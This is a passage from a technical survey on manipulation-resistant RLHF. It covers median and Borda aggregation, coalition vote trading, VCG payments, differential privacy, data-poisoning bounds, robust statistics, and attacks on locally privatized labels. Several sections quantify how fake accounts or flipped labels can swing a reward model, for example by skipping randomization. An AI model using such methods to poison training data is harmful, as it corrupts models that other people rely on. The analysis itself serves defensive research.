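where κ* measures how well the labelers' comparisons cover the best policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers. With 1,000 labelers, ten features and κ* = 1, it stays above 1 until each labeler has judged ten million pairs. This may be a weakness of the proof more than of the algorithm. The proof changes one labeler's weights at a time and adds up the errors, whereas a median can't move further than the largest single error among its inputs.

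The first term has a more serious problem. It is supposed to cover the difference between the median labeler and the average one. Contrary to the proof, that difference can persist as k grows even when extreme weights are rare. If 60% of labelers give length a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2, the average is +0.2, so long answers maximize welfare. But the median stays at −1 however many labelers take part, so the model writes short answers. The guarantee holds only for populations whose median and average are roughly equal.

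### Coalitions against a median

On a single feature, the median also resists coalitions. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) credits Moulin with showing in 1980 that it is group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can make all its members better off by lying. Suppose a coalition tries to move the median toward longer answers. Members who already want answers longer than the median can't move it by exaggerating. It rises only if someone who wants answers of the median length or shorter claims to want longer ones, and that person ends up worse off. As Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, every strategyproof rule is group strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side.

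The definition doesn't cover bribes because it requires every coalition member to gain from the new outcome. In the vote between styles A and B, B wins if 51 of A's 550 supporters switch, and B's backers could pay them to do it. The privacy bound for coalitions accounts for payments, but at ε = 0.1 it only limits the gain of a group of 51 to 99% of the full range of utility.

With several features, labelers can also trade votes. Sui and Boutilier showed in 2015 that taking the median of each feature separately is strategyproof but not group strategyproof. In the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, suppose three labelers have weights for length and warmth of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, −4), and the policy sets each feature to −1 or +1. Both medians are −1, so the model gives short, cold answers. The first two labelers each have a utility of −2 and the third has 8. If the first two both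 report (3, 3), the answers become long and warm. Their utilities rise to 2 each, but the third labeler's drops to −8, so total utility falls from 4 to −4.

A coalition that trades votes can succeed with far fewer than half the labelers. If 1,000 labelers split 550 to 450 on both length and warmth, 102 of them could reverse both results by having 51 switch their votes on length and the other 51 switch theirs on warmth. They would need to know roughly how everybody else is voting. Arribillaga and colleagues call a manipulation obvious if a coalition can recognize it without that knowledge, from the outcomes that each report leaves possible. They show that no coalition smaller than half the voters has an obvious manipulation under any rule that always elects a majority's first choice. A majority vote on each feature is such a rule. This gives some protection, but labelers can often guess which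 side is ahead.

Anyone seeking a rule that prevents vote trading may find few exactly strategyproof alternatives to a median. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) studies people who each want the outcome as near as possible to their own ideal point. It proves that a deterministic strategyproof rule must pick a value of fixed rank, such as the median, along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes if it treats everyone alike, respects unanimous wishes, moves with the reports when they all shift together, and lets no single person move the outcome arbitrarily far. The proof concerns ideal points, not linear rewards, so it is only suggestive for reward learning.

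### Ordinary RLHF

The median algorithm needs to know who gave each label, but developers more often pool all the labels and fit one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A well-known weakness of Borda count, an old voting rule, is that voters can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival falsely low.

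Suppose 550 labelers rank three styles in the order A, B, C and 450 rank them B, A, C. Style A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 77.5%. B's average is 72.5%. If 101 of B's supporters claim to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 72.45% and B has the highest score. They lied only about A and C, so a developer who checked the comparisons between A and B would find nothing wrong.

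*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It proves that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer, rewards are linear, and the model faces the same mix of comparisons in use as in training. The proof also assumes that the model chooses between two answers with the Bradley-Terry probability for their fitted rewards. The fitted model then gives everyone the same expected utility as drawing a labeler at random for each comparison and following their choice. Under that procedure, a false label can only raise the chance of an answer that the labeler likes less. In the example with three styles, B's supporters would get more of C, less of A and no more of B by labeling falsely.

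The two results differ because they assume different uses of the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer looks for the highest-scoring answer, so a small shift in the scores can change which answer is chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumption corresponds to η = 1 with a starting model that gives both answers equal probability. With 550 supporters of A and 450 of B, the trained model would then write in style A 55% of the time, rather than seven times as often as in style B, as it does at η = 10. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so the Borda account seems closer to how developers use reward models.

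Even at η = 1, the result fails if honest labelers are inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that labelers then always gain by exaggerating their preferences. A labeler who would honestly pick the better answer 73% of the time gains by picking it 95% of the time, and gains more by always picking it. This lie is mild because it never reverses a preference, and if every labeler told it, the result would approach the one for fully consistent labelers.

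When all labelers judge the same mix of comparisons, that result amounts to a random dictatorship, in which each labeler's wishes prevail in proportion to their share of the labels. The welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on four datasets of human choices, including one of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. It lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare on these datasets, so the worst cases may be uncommon.

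### Paying labelers

Several researchers have proposed paying labelers to be honest. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, most of these schemes extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges participants for the loss they cause others, as Huang and Kannan's payments do. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. They also mention a scheme by Hao and Duan that instead gradually gives more weight to the most accurate labeler, which requires a way to measure accuracy.

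VCG payments make honesty optimal for each person alone, but groups can manipulate them easily, as *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) notes. Suppose 550 labelers value style A at $100 and 450 value style B at $100. If one supporter of B claims a value of $20,000, B wins, but that person must pay $10,100 for something worth $100 to them. If two supporters do this, neither pays anything, because B would still win without either one of them. The budgeting paper argues that coalitions against its own version would be unstable because some member could always do better by breaking the agreement, but this argument doesn't apply to one person with two fake accounts.

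### Comparison with differential privacy

If a reward model has labeler-level differential privacy, the 2ε bound on the gain from lying also applies to any policy computed from that model alone. Differential privacy doesn't require linear rewards or a box of possible policies. Neither Cho and Sun nor Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion about lying, because they study privacy and accuracy, not incentives.

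Nobody seems to have published a proof of the incentive bound for RLHF specifically. The bound follows from McSherry and Talwar's argument about incentives and the post-processing property. Both hold for any differentially private computation, so combining them is sound unless the developer reuses the raw labels, for instance to choose between trained policies.

A private method can exceed the 1/k limit because it is only approximately strategyproof. In the hard case from the proof, the labelers all have different favorites but share a second choice. With 1,000 labelers and 1,100 answers, the shared choice has a total reward of nearly 1,000, while every other answer has about 1 or less. At ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism picks the shared choice almost every time, whereas an exactly strategyproof method might achieve only a thousandth of that welfare. The mechanism's noise matters most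 in small groups. With ten labelers and 100 answers, the same mechanism would pick the shared choice only 1.6% of the time.

The median's incentive bound improves as each labeler judges more pairs, and the algorithm adds no noise. The privacy bound is the same however few pairs a labeler judges and however they produce their labels, so it also covers labelers who flip a few chosen comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave such labelers out of their model.

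## Theorems on data poisoning and robust statistics

The incentive theorems don't protect against attackers who will persist however little effect they have, so a developer also needs a limit on the damage they can do. Differential privacy limits the damage from a fixed number of dishonest labelers, regardless of how many honest ones take part. Methods from robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, are instead designed to tolerate a fixed fraction of bad data.

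### A limit on every attack

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who knows the whole training set and the training method, including how the method generates its noise. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is which noise values training will draw. They may change, add or delete up to k items. A cost C, which is low when the trained model is close to what the attacker wants, expresses their goal. J(D) is the expected cost after training on the clean data D, and J(D̃) is the expected cost after training on the poisoned data D̃. If C is never negative and training is ε-differentially private, then

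J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The proof starts with a single changed item. The average of any non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows how often it exceeds each level a, so

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da.

For each level a, the models that cost more than a form a set of possible outcomes, and the definition of differential privacy applies to that set:

Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D̃)) > a].

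Integrating both sides over a gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃), which is the theorem for k = 1. The theorem for general k follows by changing the k items one at a time and applying this bound at each change.

To cut their expected cost by a factor τ, an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε items. At ε = 0.1 per labeler, halving the cost takes at least 7 labelers and cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47.

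The bound holds for any attack method, including ones not yet invented, because the proof depends only on the original and altered datasets. More computing power or a better search for damaging labels does not change it. The developer can publish the training code but has to keep the random numbers secret.

The lower bound on how many labelers an attacker needs depends on how the attacker's goal is expressed. Suppose that after honest training a model would repeat a false claim 0.1% of the time, and the attacker wants 50%. If the cost is 1 whenever the claim fails to appear and 0 otherwise, the expected cost has to fall from 0.999 to 0.5, and the theorem shows only that this takes at least 7 labelers. Ma and colleagues also prove a version for costs that are never positive, which are equivalent to rewards with the sign reversed. In that version, corrupting k labelers multiplies the expected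 reward by at most e^(kε), so raising the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 500 takes at least 63 labelers. Both bounds are valid, so the developer can rely on the larger. If the model would already have repeated the claim 25% of the time, the larger bound would be only 7. Privacy therefore protects best against outcomes that honest training makes very unlikely.

These figures are minimums, and real attacks may need many more labelers. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, attacks did less damage than the theorem allows.

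### The weaker bound for DP-SGD

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, each changed item can also lower the cost by a small fixed amount. If the cost lies between 0 and some maximum C̄, one change gives

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(D) − C̄δ),

and k changes give

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0, the attacker can reduce the cost but never bring it to zero. With δ above zero, the theorem's lower bound on the cost reaches zero after a finite number of changes, so the theorem no longer rules out an attack that always succeeds. If the cost starts at its maximum of 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound reaches zero at 93 labelers for δ = 0.00001 and at 47 for δ = 0.001.

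A δ of 0.00001 hardly matters for small groups and common outcomes. Ten labelers could lower that cost to about 0.37 with or without it. It matters much more for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance after honest training, one labeler can raise that chance to 1.1 in a million when δ = 0, but to about 11 in a million when δ = 0.00001.

A single pair of ε and δ also understates the protection DP-SGD gives, since the same training run satisfies many pairs, with smaller δ at larger ε. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve of valid pairs to prove stronger guarantees. These apply to the answer that randomized training produces most often, and they can also cover an attacker who alters the model's input after training. The paper tests them on small image datasets. Estimating the most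 common answer requires training many models, which would be very expensive with language models.

### What robust statistics asks for

A robust estimator stays close to the truth when part of its data is bad. To describe the bad data, theorists now mostly use the strong contamination model, in which an adversary sees n honest data points, drawn independently from the same distribution, and replaces a fraction α of them with anything they like. In an older model by Peter Huber, the adversary picks a distribution for the bad points without seeing the honest data and cannot remove honest points. Fake accounts that vote without knowing the other labels fit Huber's model fairly well. Bribery requires the strong model, because a bribed labeler's honest labels disappear from the data.

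*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) proposed robust estimators as a starting point for private ones. Its simplest example is the median. Suppose 1,000 labelers each state their ideal answer length, and the honest replies follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. If 100 labelers who wanted short answers instead ask for a million words, the median only moves from 300 to about 325. If 300 do so, it moves to about 384. By contrast, group privacy at ε = 0.1 allows 100 labelers to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^10, or about 22,000, so it gives no practical protection against them.

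The median itself isn't differentially private, because it contains no noise. Adding the right amount of noise is difficult because robustness theorems assume well-behaved data, whereas a privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset. Dwork and Lei's solution, called propose-test-release, has three steps:

1. Propose a limit on how far one person could move the result on the data at hand.
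2. Count how many replies would have to change before that limit failed, and add noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is high, release the result with noise in proportion to the limit. Otherwise, refuse to answer.

### From privacy to robustness

Every private method is robust to some extent. Suppose that a method gives a bad result with probability β on honest data. By group privacy, this probability is at most e^(kε) · β after k people lie. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turn this observation into a general theorem. With δ = 0, a private method stays accurate under a corruption fraction of about

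α ≈ log(1/β)/(εn).

The size of the group a method can withstand thus depends on how rarely it fails when everyone is honest. In the 1,000-labeler vote between styles A and B, the exponential mechanism picks B 0.669% of the time at ε = 0.1. If the developer accepts a 1% risk of picking B, group privacy guarantees that limit for only up to four labelers switching from A to B. With 100,000 labelers split in the same proportions, the chance of picking B falls to about e^(−500), and the guarantee holds for up to about 4,950 switches. That is close to the best any rule could do, because 5,000 switches would tie the vote.

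A method can therefore withstand a constant share of liars as n grows only if its failure probability shrinks exponentially with n. Georgiev and Hopkins show that the best private methods for many standard problems achieve this, at least when computing time is unlimited. Repeated runs are the usual way to make a randomized algorithm more reliable, but each run on private data weakens the privacy guarantee.

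The theorem also requires δ to be exponentially small, far below the values developers normally use. Suppose the rule for 100,000 labelers had δ = 0.000001 and still failed with probability e^(−500) on honest labels. Once the δ terms for a group are added up, the guarantee of at most a 1% risk of failure would cover only 69 liars instead of 4,950. Particular methods may tolerate more liars, but one could not prove that from the privacy parameters alone.

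### From robustness to privacy

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently show the less obvious converse, that any robust estimator can be turned into a private one. For each possible answer, their method counts how many data points would have to change before the robust estimator gave that answer, or one close to it. It then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to exp(−ε × count/2), or a similar expression.

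This is a case of the exponential mechanism, which is private here because one person's data can change each count by at most one. It is accurate because a robust estimator gives a very wrong answer only after many changes to the data. In the example of answer lengths, about 100 replies would have to change to bring the median to 325 words, and about 341 to bring it to 400 words. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism is therefore about 0.7% as likely to output 325 words as the true median, and about 25 million times less likely to output 400 words than the true median.

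Combining the two directions, Asi and colleagues conclude that privacy and robustness are equally demanding when the task is to estimate a single number. The smallest error that an ε-private method can guarantee is the same, up to a constant factor, as the smallest error achievable when an adversary corrupts a fraction

α ≈ log(n)/(nε)

of the data. For 1,000 labelers and ε = 0.1, this is 6.9/100, or about 7%, which is 69 labelers. For 100,000 labelers it is only about 0.12%, or 115 people.

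The 7% figure gives only an order of magnitude and does not guarantee safety against that many liars. If a private estimator fails once in 1,000 times on honest data, group privacy allows it to fail almost every time when 69 people lie. If it fails once in a million times, 69 liars can raise that to about once in 1,000. The converse, which builds a private estimator from a robust one, has larger constants. If honest data alone would give an error of about 3% of the possible range, the theorem requires a robust estimator that can withstand 22% corruption to build a private one that fails at most once in 1,000 times.

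### Where the equivalence stops

Converting a robust estimator into a private one gets harder as the number of parameters d grows, and a reward model has many parameters. The private estimator is unlikely to return any particular wrong answer, but the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with d, so the corruption that the robust estimator has to withstand grows roughly in proportion to d. In the example where the estimator had to withstand corruption of 22% of the data to estimate one number, it would have to withstand 85% to estimate ten, and no estimator can withstand the corruption of more than half its data. The developer would have to recruit more labelers or accept a larger ε.

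Computing time is another obstacle. The algorithm has to check every way of changing the data to find the count for a single answer, and there may be an enormous number of answers. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some important cases, such as estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian (bell-curve) data in many dimensions. These versions use sum of squares, a technique that replaces a hard optimization problem with an easier one whose solution is still good enough.

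Some of the computing time may be unavoidable. Georgiev and Hopkins consider learning a parity function, where a label depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to some hidden set of questions is odd or even. This is easy when all the labels are correct, but NP-hard when even a small share are false, so probably no efficient algorithm exists for that case. A private learner that almost never failed would also be robust to false labels, so an efficient one would solve the NP-hard problem. Efficient private learners of parity functions must therefore fail more often than slow ones, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is wrong.

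Similar evidence exists for the much simpler task of estimating an average. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slow private method can come within about d/(εn) of the average of the data. If failures must be extremely rare, efficient methods apparently cannot get the error below about d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)), assuming a standard conjecture about what efficient algorithms can do. With d = 100 dimensions, n = 1 million data points and ε = 1, the error for efficient methods is at least about ten times that of the slow method.

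The most serious difficulty with preference data may be the assumption that honest data come from one well-behaved distribution. Suppose that, of 1,000 honest labelers, 510 want answers of 100 words and 490 want answers of 500. The median is 100 words, but if 11 people switch sides it jumps to 500. In the longer version of their paper, Dwork and Lei (2008) identify this as the bad case for a median. When hardly any replies lie near the middle, one person's effect on the result does not shrink as more people take part. Propose-test-release would probably return no answer here. An exponential mechanism that chose between the two lengths by vote, with ε = 0.1, would select the less popular one 27% of the time even if everybody were honest.

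In a divided population, the privacy guarantee still holds because it covers every dataset, but the accuracy guarantee fails. Robust estimators can also mistake an honest minority for an attack. If 5% of labelers speak a dialect that the others find hard to read, their labels may look just like those of a coalition that controls 5% of the accounts. The strong contamination model has only one honest distribution, so an estimator that discards the minority's labels can still meet its guarantee.

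### Withstanding a constant share of bad data

Kamath (2025) explains in the survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that if honest data come from one Gaussian distribution with a known variance, the median of n replies has an error of at most about 1/√n + α for any corrupted fraction α below a third. The first term shrinks toward zero as more people take part, but the second stays, because an adversary who controls 10% of a million replies can shift the result about as far as one who controls 10% of a thousand. Still, the error is bounded even with 100,000 liars among a million people, while group privacy at a fixed ε only gives a useful bound for a small multiple of 1/ε people.

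Keeping the error this small is much harder in many dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate can give an error of about α√d. For 1,000 coordinates and 5% corruption, leaving out constants, that is 1.6 standard deviations. John Tukey proposed a median in the 1970s that avoids the factor of √d, but computing it is NP-hard. The first efficient methods with little or no dependence on d appeared in 2016. Bad points can move the mean far only if they also spread the data unusually widely in some direction, so these methods look for such directions. The best of them has an error of about α√(log(1/α)), or 0.09 standard deviations in the same example.

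Clipping, which most private training relies on, also gives some protection of this kind. If DP-SGD caps every labeler's gradient at length C, a fraction α of dishonest labelers can move the average gradient by at most 2αC in each round, even when the group is too large for the privacy bound to be useful. But small shifts in the same direction can add up over many rounds. Kamath notes that a clipped mean has an error of about α√d under corruption. Honest points in d dimensions typically lie about √d from the center, so a cap that leaves most of them unchanged also lets a fraction α of dishonest points shift the mean by about α√d.

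A method can be designed for both privacy and robustness. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gave one of the first efficient estimators that is private and tolerates a constant share of bad data. To estimate the mean and covariance of Gaussian data in d dimensions, it needs a number of data points that grows with the eighth power of d. For ten dimensions, that is at least 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this growth to roughly the square of d.

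For a mean alone, when the honest data need only have bounded variance, Kamath describes an efficient ε-private estimator with an error of about

√(d/n) + √(d/(nε)) + √(log(1/β)/(nε)) + √α.

With 100,000 people, ten dimensions, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the first three terms add up to about 0.06 standard deviations, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 5,000 people lie, the last term adds 0.22. Recruiting more honest people would reduce the first three terms, but the last would shrink only if the liars became a smaller share of the total.

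## Theorems on learning rewards from privatized labels

The poisoning bounds assume that attackers can't interfere with the noise. This assumption is reasonable under central privacy, but under local privacy an attacker can often skip the randomization. Manipulation can then be easier than with no privacy.

### Correcting for randomized response

Randomized response at ε = 0.1 keeps only 52.5% of labels unchanged, so a reward model fitted directly to its output would predict that people are almost indifferent between answers. If one answer's true reward is three points higher than another's, 95% of labelers prefer it, but it wins only about 52% of the privatized comparisons and its fitted lead shrinks to about 0.09 points.

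Zhou and colleagues undo this shrinkage by adjusting each label the developer receives. If z is 1 when the label favors the first answer and 0 when it favors the second, they replace z with

c(ε) · (z − 1/(e^ε + 1)), where c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 0.1, a received 1 becomes about 10.5 and a received 0 becomes about −9.5. If the true label is 1, the average is 0.525 × 10.5 − 0.475 × 9.5 = 1. The log-likelihood in logistic regression is linear in the label, so labels that are correct on average give a log-likelihood that is correct on average.

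The two adjusted values differ by c(ε), which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. An attacker who lies but still randomizes the lie changes the expected adjusted label by 1, while one who reverses the label after randomization changes it by c(ε).

Suppose 100,000 labelers vote on styles A and B, and A leads by 10,000 votes. After randomized response at ε = 0.1, A's expected lead among the received labels is only about 500, with a standard deviation of about 316. If everyone is honest, A still wins 94% of the time. But an attacker can cancel this expected lead with about 500 fake accounts that all send B without randomizing. If those accounts had to randomize their votes, the attacker would need 10,000 of them, the same number as without privacy. At ε = 1, an attacker who skips the randomization needs about 4,600 accounts.

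The developer can't fix this by leaving out the correction, because multiplying every vote by the same number doesn't change which style is ahead. The attacker has an advantage because the noise has hidden most of the honest majority. Under central privacy, 500 fake accounts would leave A 9,500 votes ahead.

### Every local method has this weakness

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that replacing randomized response with another local method doesn't solve the problem. Local privacy requires each person's message to be almost independent of their data, so even a large change in opinion changes the messages only slightly. An attacker can therefore imitate a large change in opinion by producing that small difference directly.

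Suppose that n people each answer yes or no and an attacker controls m of them. For any local method, there is an attack that makes an evenly divided population look like an honest one in which the share of yes answers is higher by about

(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n).

Ignoring constants, an attacker who controls 1% of participants can imitate a ten-percentage-point shift at ε = 0.1. Randomized response does no worse than this, so it is about as resistant as a local method for yes-or-no questions can be. The theorem covers methods in which no participant's instructions depend on earlier answers. This includes labeling a fixed set of comparisons, but perhaps not online training, where the developer chooses new comparisons based on earlier labels.

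Questions with more possible answers are more vulnerable, because with d options the attacker's influence on the estimated frequencies grows by a factor of about √d/ε instead of 1/ε. If a developer asked users which of 100 topics mattered most, with ε = 0.1, an attacker with about 1% of the accounts could make the results meaningless. Cheu and colleagues also found that popular methods for such questions are much easier to manipulate than the best ones, even when both are equally accurate with honest participants.

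### Checking that labelers randomize

One remedy is to make the randomization verifiable. *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) does this by adapting a cryptographic version of randomized response. In outline, the labeler's device prepares a batch of sealed answers and proves that true and false ones appear in the agreed proportion. At ε = 0.1, 525 out of 1,000 would be true. The developer opens one without learning whether it is true or false, and the device can't detect which one was opened. An attacker therefore can't keep restarting until the developer receives the answer the attacker wants.

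Kato and colleagues describe the extra computation as acceptable. Their method doesn't stop labelers from lying about the preference itself, a problem they leave to game theory and to methods for judging how reliable each source is. Verification removes only the weakness that local privacy introduced. In the example with 100,000 labelers, it would raise the number of fake accounts needed from 500 back to 10,000.

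Cheu and colleagues mention software attestation, in which a device proves that it is running unmodified code. They also recommend cryptographic methods that let many devices jointly imitate central privacy, without anyone having to trust the developer with raw labels. A company whose labelers work on its own website can more simply flip the labels on its server, if the labelers are willing to let the server see their true choices.

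### Corruption before and after the noise

Zhou and colleagues work out what an adversary who controls up to a fraction α of the labels can do to a reward model in each case. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner estimates the weights from the adjusted labels. It doesn't need to know which kind of attack it faces. With probability at least 1 − β, and leaving out constants, the error in the weights is at most

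- α/(γξ) + c(ε)/(γξ) · √(log(1/β)/n) if the corruption comes first, and
- c(ε) · α/(γξ) + c(ε)/(γξ) · √(log(1/β)/n) if the noise comes first.

Here ξ measures how well the comparisons cover the features. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because once nearly everyone prefers the same answer, a label gives little information about how much higher its reward is. The learned policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most twice the error in the weights.

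The proof separates the errors caused by honest labelers' inconsistency, by randomized response flipping some labels, and by corrupted labels. The first two average out as n grows, but the third doesn't, because the adversary can push all the corrupted labels in the same direction. At most αn labels are corrupted, and each is off by at most 1 if the adversary acts before the noise is added, or at most c(ε) if the adversary acts afterward.

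Suppose there are ten features, covered as evenly as possible, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If 1% of the labels are corrupt, the first term is about 0.5 when the corruption precedes the noise. When the corruption follows the noise, the term is 1.1 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1. A value of 10 is several times the range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.1. More data doesn't reduce the first term, because n appears only in the second. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the second term falls from 1.8 with a million labels to 0.18 with 100 million.

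These are upper bounds, so the true damage could be smaller. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor c(ε) is unavoidable when the comparisons cover every feature. Researchers have proved this only for the simpler problem of estimating an average. Without good coverage, an adversary can concentrate false labels on the few comparisons that reveal anything about a rare feature. The corruption terms are then proportional to √α and c(ε)√α, though Zhou and colleagues suspect that a better method could reduce the second.

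The same factor c(ε) appears for RLHF and DPO, but the DPO bound requires comparisons that cover every policy that training could produce. RLHF with cautious reward estimates needs comparisons that cover only the policy it is supposed to match. The corrected DPO loss is the same as the loss in rDPO, an earlier method that Chowdhury and others designed for labels that flip at random with a known probability. Their analysis implied that halving the error takes sixteen times as many labels, but Zhou and colleagues show that four times as many are enough.

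Mandal and co-authors (2024) studied RLHF with corrupted data but without privacy. According to Zhou and colleagues, their bound grows with α^(1/4), while the newer bound grows with √α. At 1% corruption, these factors are 0.32 and 0.10. With good coverage of every feature, the error in Mandal and co-authors' analysis is nearly proportional to α, but also grows with the square root of the number of features. Zhou and colleagues also found that the earlier proof mistakenly left out the factor 1/γ. However, Mandal and co-authors allow the adversary to change the prompts and answers as well as the labels. This adversary is closer to a chatbot user, who writes the prompts, so their weaker bound may be more relevant to data from ordinary users.

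### A test on GPT-2-large

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the order matters for a neural network too. They had GPT-4o write 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious answer and a risky one, and always labeled the cautious answer as better. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, on 85% of the examples. A larger model then compared GPT-2-large's answers to the test questions with its answers from before preference training.

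With 10% corruption and ε = 0.5, the trained model won 64.4% of these comparisons when the corruption came before the noise and 58.6% when it came after. At ε = 1, the figures were 69.6% and 65.4%. The results varied by three to five points across the five training runs, so the difference at ε = 1 could be due to chance.

In this test, the corrupted labels were chosen at random and all set to the wrong answer. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the training labels are false if the corruption comes before randomized response, and about 44% if it comes after. The first figure is lower because randomized response flips some of the attacker's false labels back to true ones. The theorem allows for an adversary who chooses the most damaging labels to corrupt, but the experiment didn't include one.

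The correction also helped when there was no corruption. The model trained with it won 59.0% of comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 65.8% at ε = 0.5, while the model trained with ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels won 55.4% and 60.4%.

### What privacy costs honest labelers

Local privacy increases the number of labels needed even without an attacker. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* shows that n privatized labels are about as useful as n/c(ε)² ordinary ones. A million privatized labels would be about as useful as 214,000 ordinary ones at ε = 1 and 2,500 at ε = 0.1. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better.

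Central privacy adds less error than local privacy. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) protects each whole record, consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose among N possible policies, scoring each by the squared difference between the preferences it implies and the labels. A single record can change this score by at most 4, whereas the usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one record could change the score enormously.

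Apart from factors for coverage and the size of the rewards, the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most about

(1 + 1/√ε) · √(log(N/β)/n) + √α.

At ε = 0.1, the privacy factor is 4.2, compared with 20 for local privacy. Reaching the same accuracy as without privacy would take about 17 times as many labels, instead of 400 times. The corruption term doesn't depend on ε, so a fixed share of false labels can do the same damage with central noise as without privacy.

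The method is impractical because it must score every possible policy, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a benchmark for faster algorithms. For linear rewards with d features, privacy adds about √d/√(nε) to its error. Two earlier papers allowed δ above zero and achieved an added error of (d · log(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(nε), which is about a third as large with 1,000 features and δ = 0.000001.

The private reward model of Cho and Sun also protects whole records, but it uses DP-SGD, which is practical. For linear rewards and comparisons that cover every feature, the shortfall of the policy derived from it is about

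ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data and the second is the cost of privacy. The second is smaller once n exceeds 1/ε², which is only 100 records at ε = 0.1. They also prove that no private method can do substantially better when n is at least about d/ε.

The experiments tested the method on Gemma-2B-IT, a small chatbot model from Google, with 32,000 training comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The private reward model agreed with the human choice in 58.9% of test comparisons at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Private DPO reached about 52% at both settings, and a version of RLHF that also privatized the policy training reached about 53%.

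The comparison is slightly uneven because Cho and Sun judged their own method by its reward scores but the other two by whether the trained policy gave the preferred answer a higher probability, which depends on things like length as well as quality. They also didn't measure how good the resulting chatbots' answers were.

They also measured the policies directly in simulations where they knew the true rewards. With 1,000 records, ε = 1 and η = 0.5, their policy's shortfall was 0.024, against 0.059 for private RLHF and 0.270 for private DPO. The private RLHF and private DPO policies were both worse than the starting model. With only 100 records and η = 2, however, private DPO beat their method, because a high η amplifies errors in the reward model.

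### Limiting one labeler

Neither of these central methods directly limits what a labeler with many records can do. With ε = 0.5, as in Cho and Sun's experiment, the bound for a labeler with 50 records would be e^25, which gives no protection.

A developer could use a smaller ε. For a limit of 0.1 on a labeler with 50 records, each record would need ε = 0.002. The error added by privacy would then exceed the ordinary error until there were about 250,000 records. With 50,000 records from 1,000 such labelers, it would be about five times the ordinary error.

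The labeler-level method of Zhang and colleagues is the one that directly limits a single labeler, provided that the prompts and answers are fixed. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Select a random group of labelers and average the gradients from each person's labels.
2. Check, with some added noise, whether most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, stop training.
3. Drop anyone whose average is close to fewer than half of the others, and keep everyone whose average is close to at least two-thirds. In between, keep people with a probability that rises with the number of close neighbors.
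4. Average the remaining gradients and add noise in proportion to the distance that counts as close.

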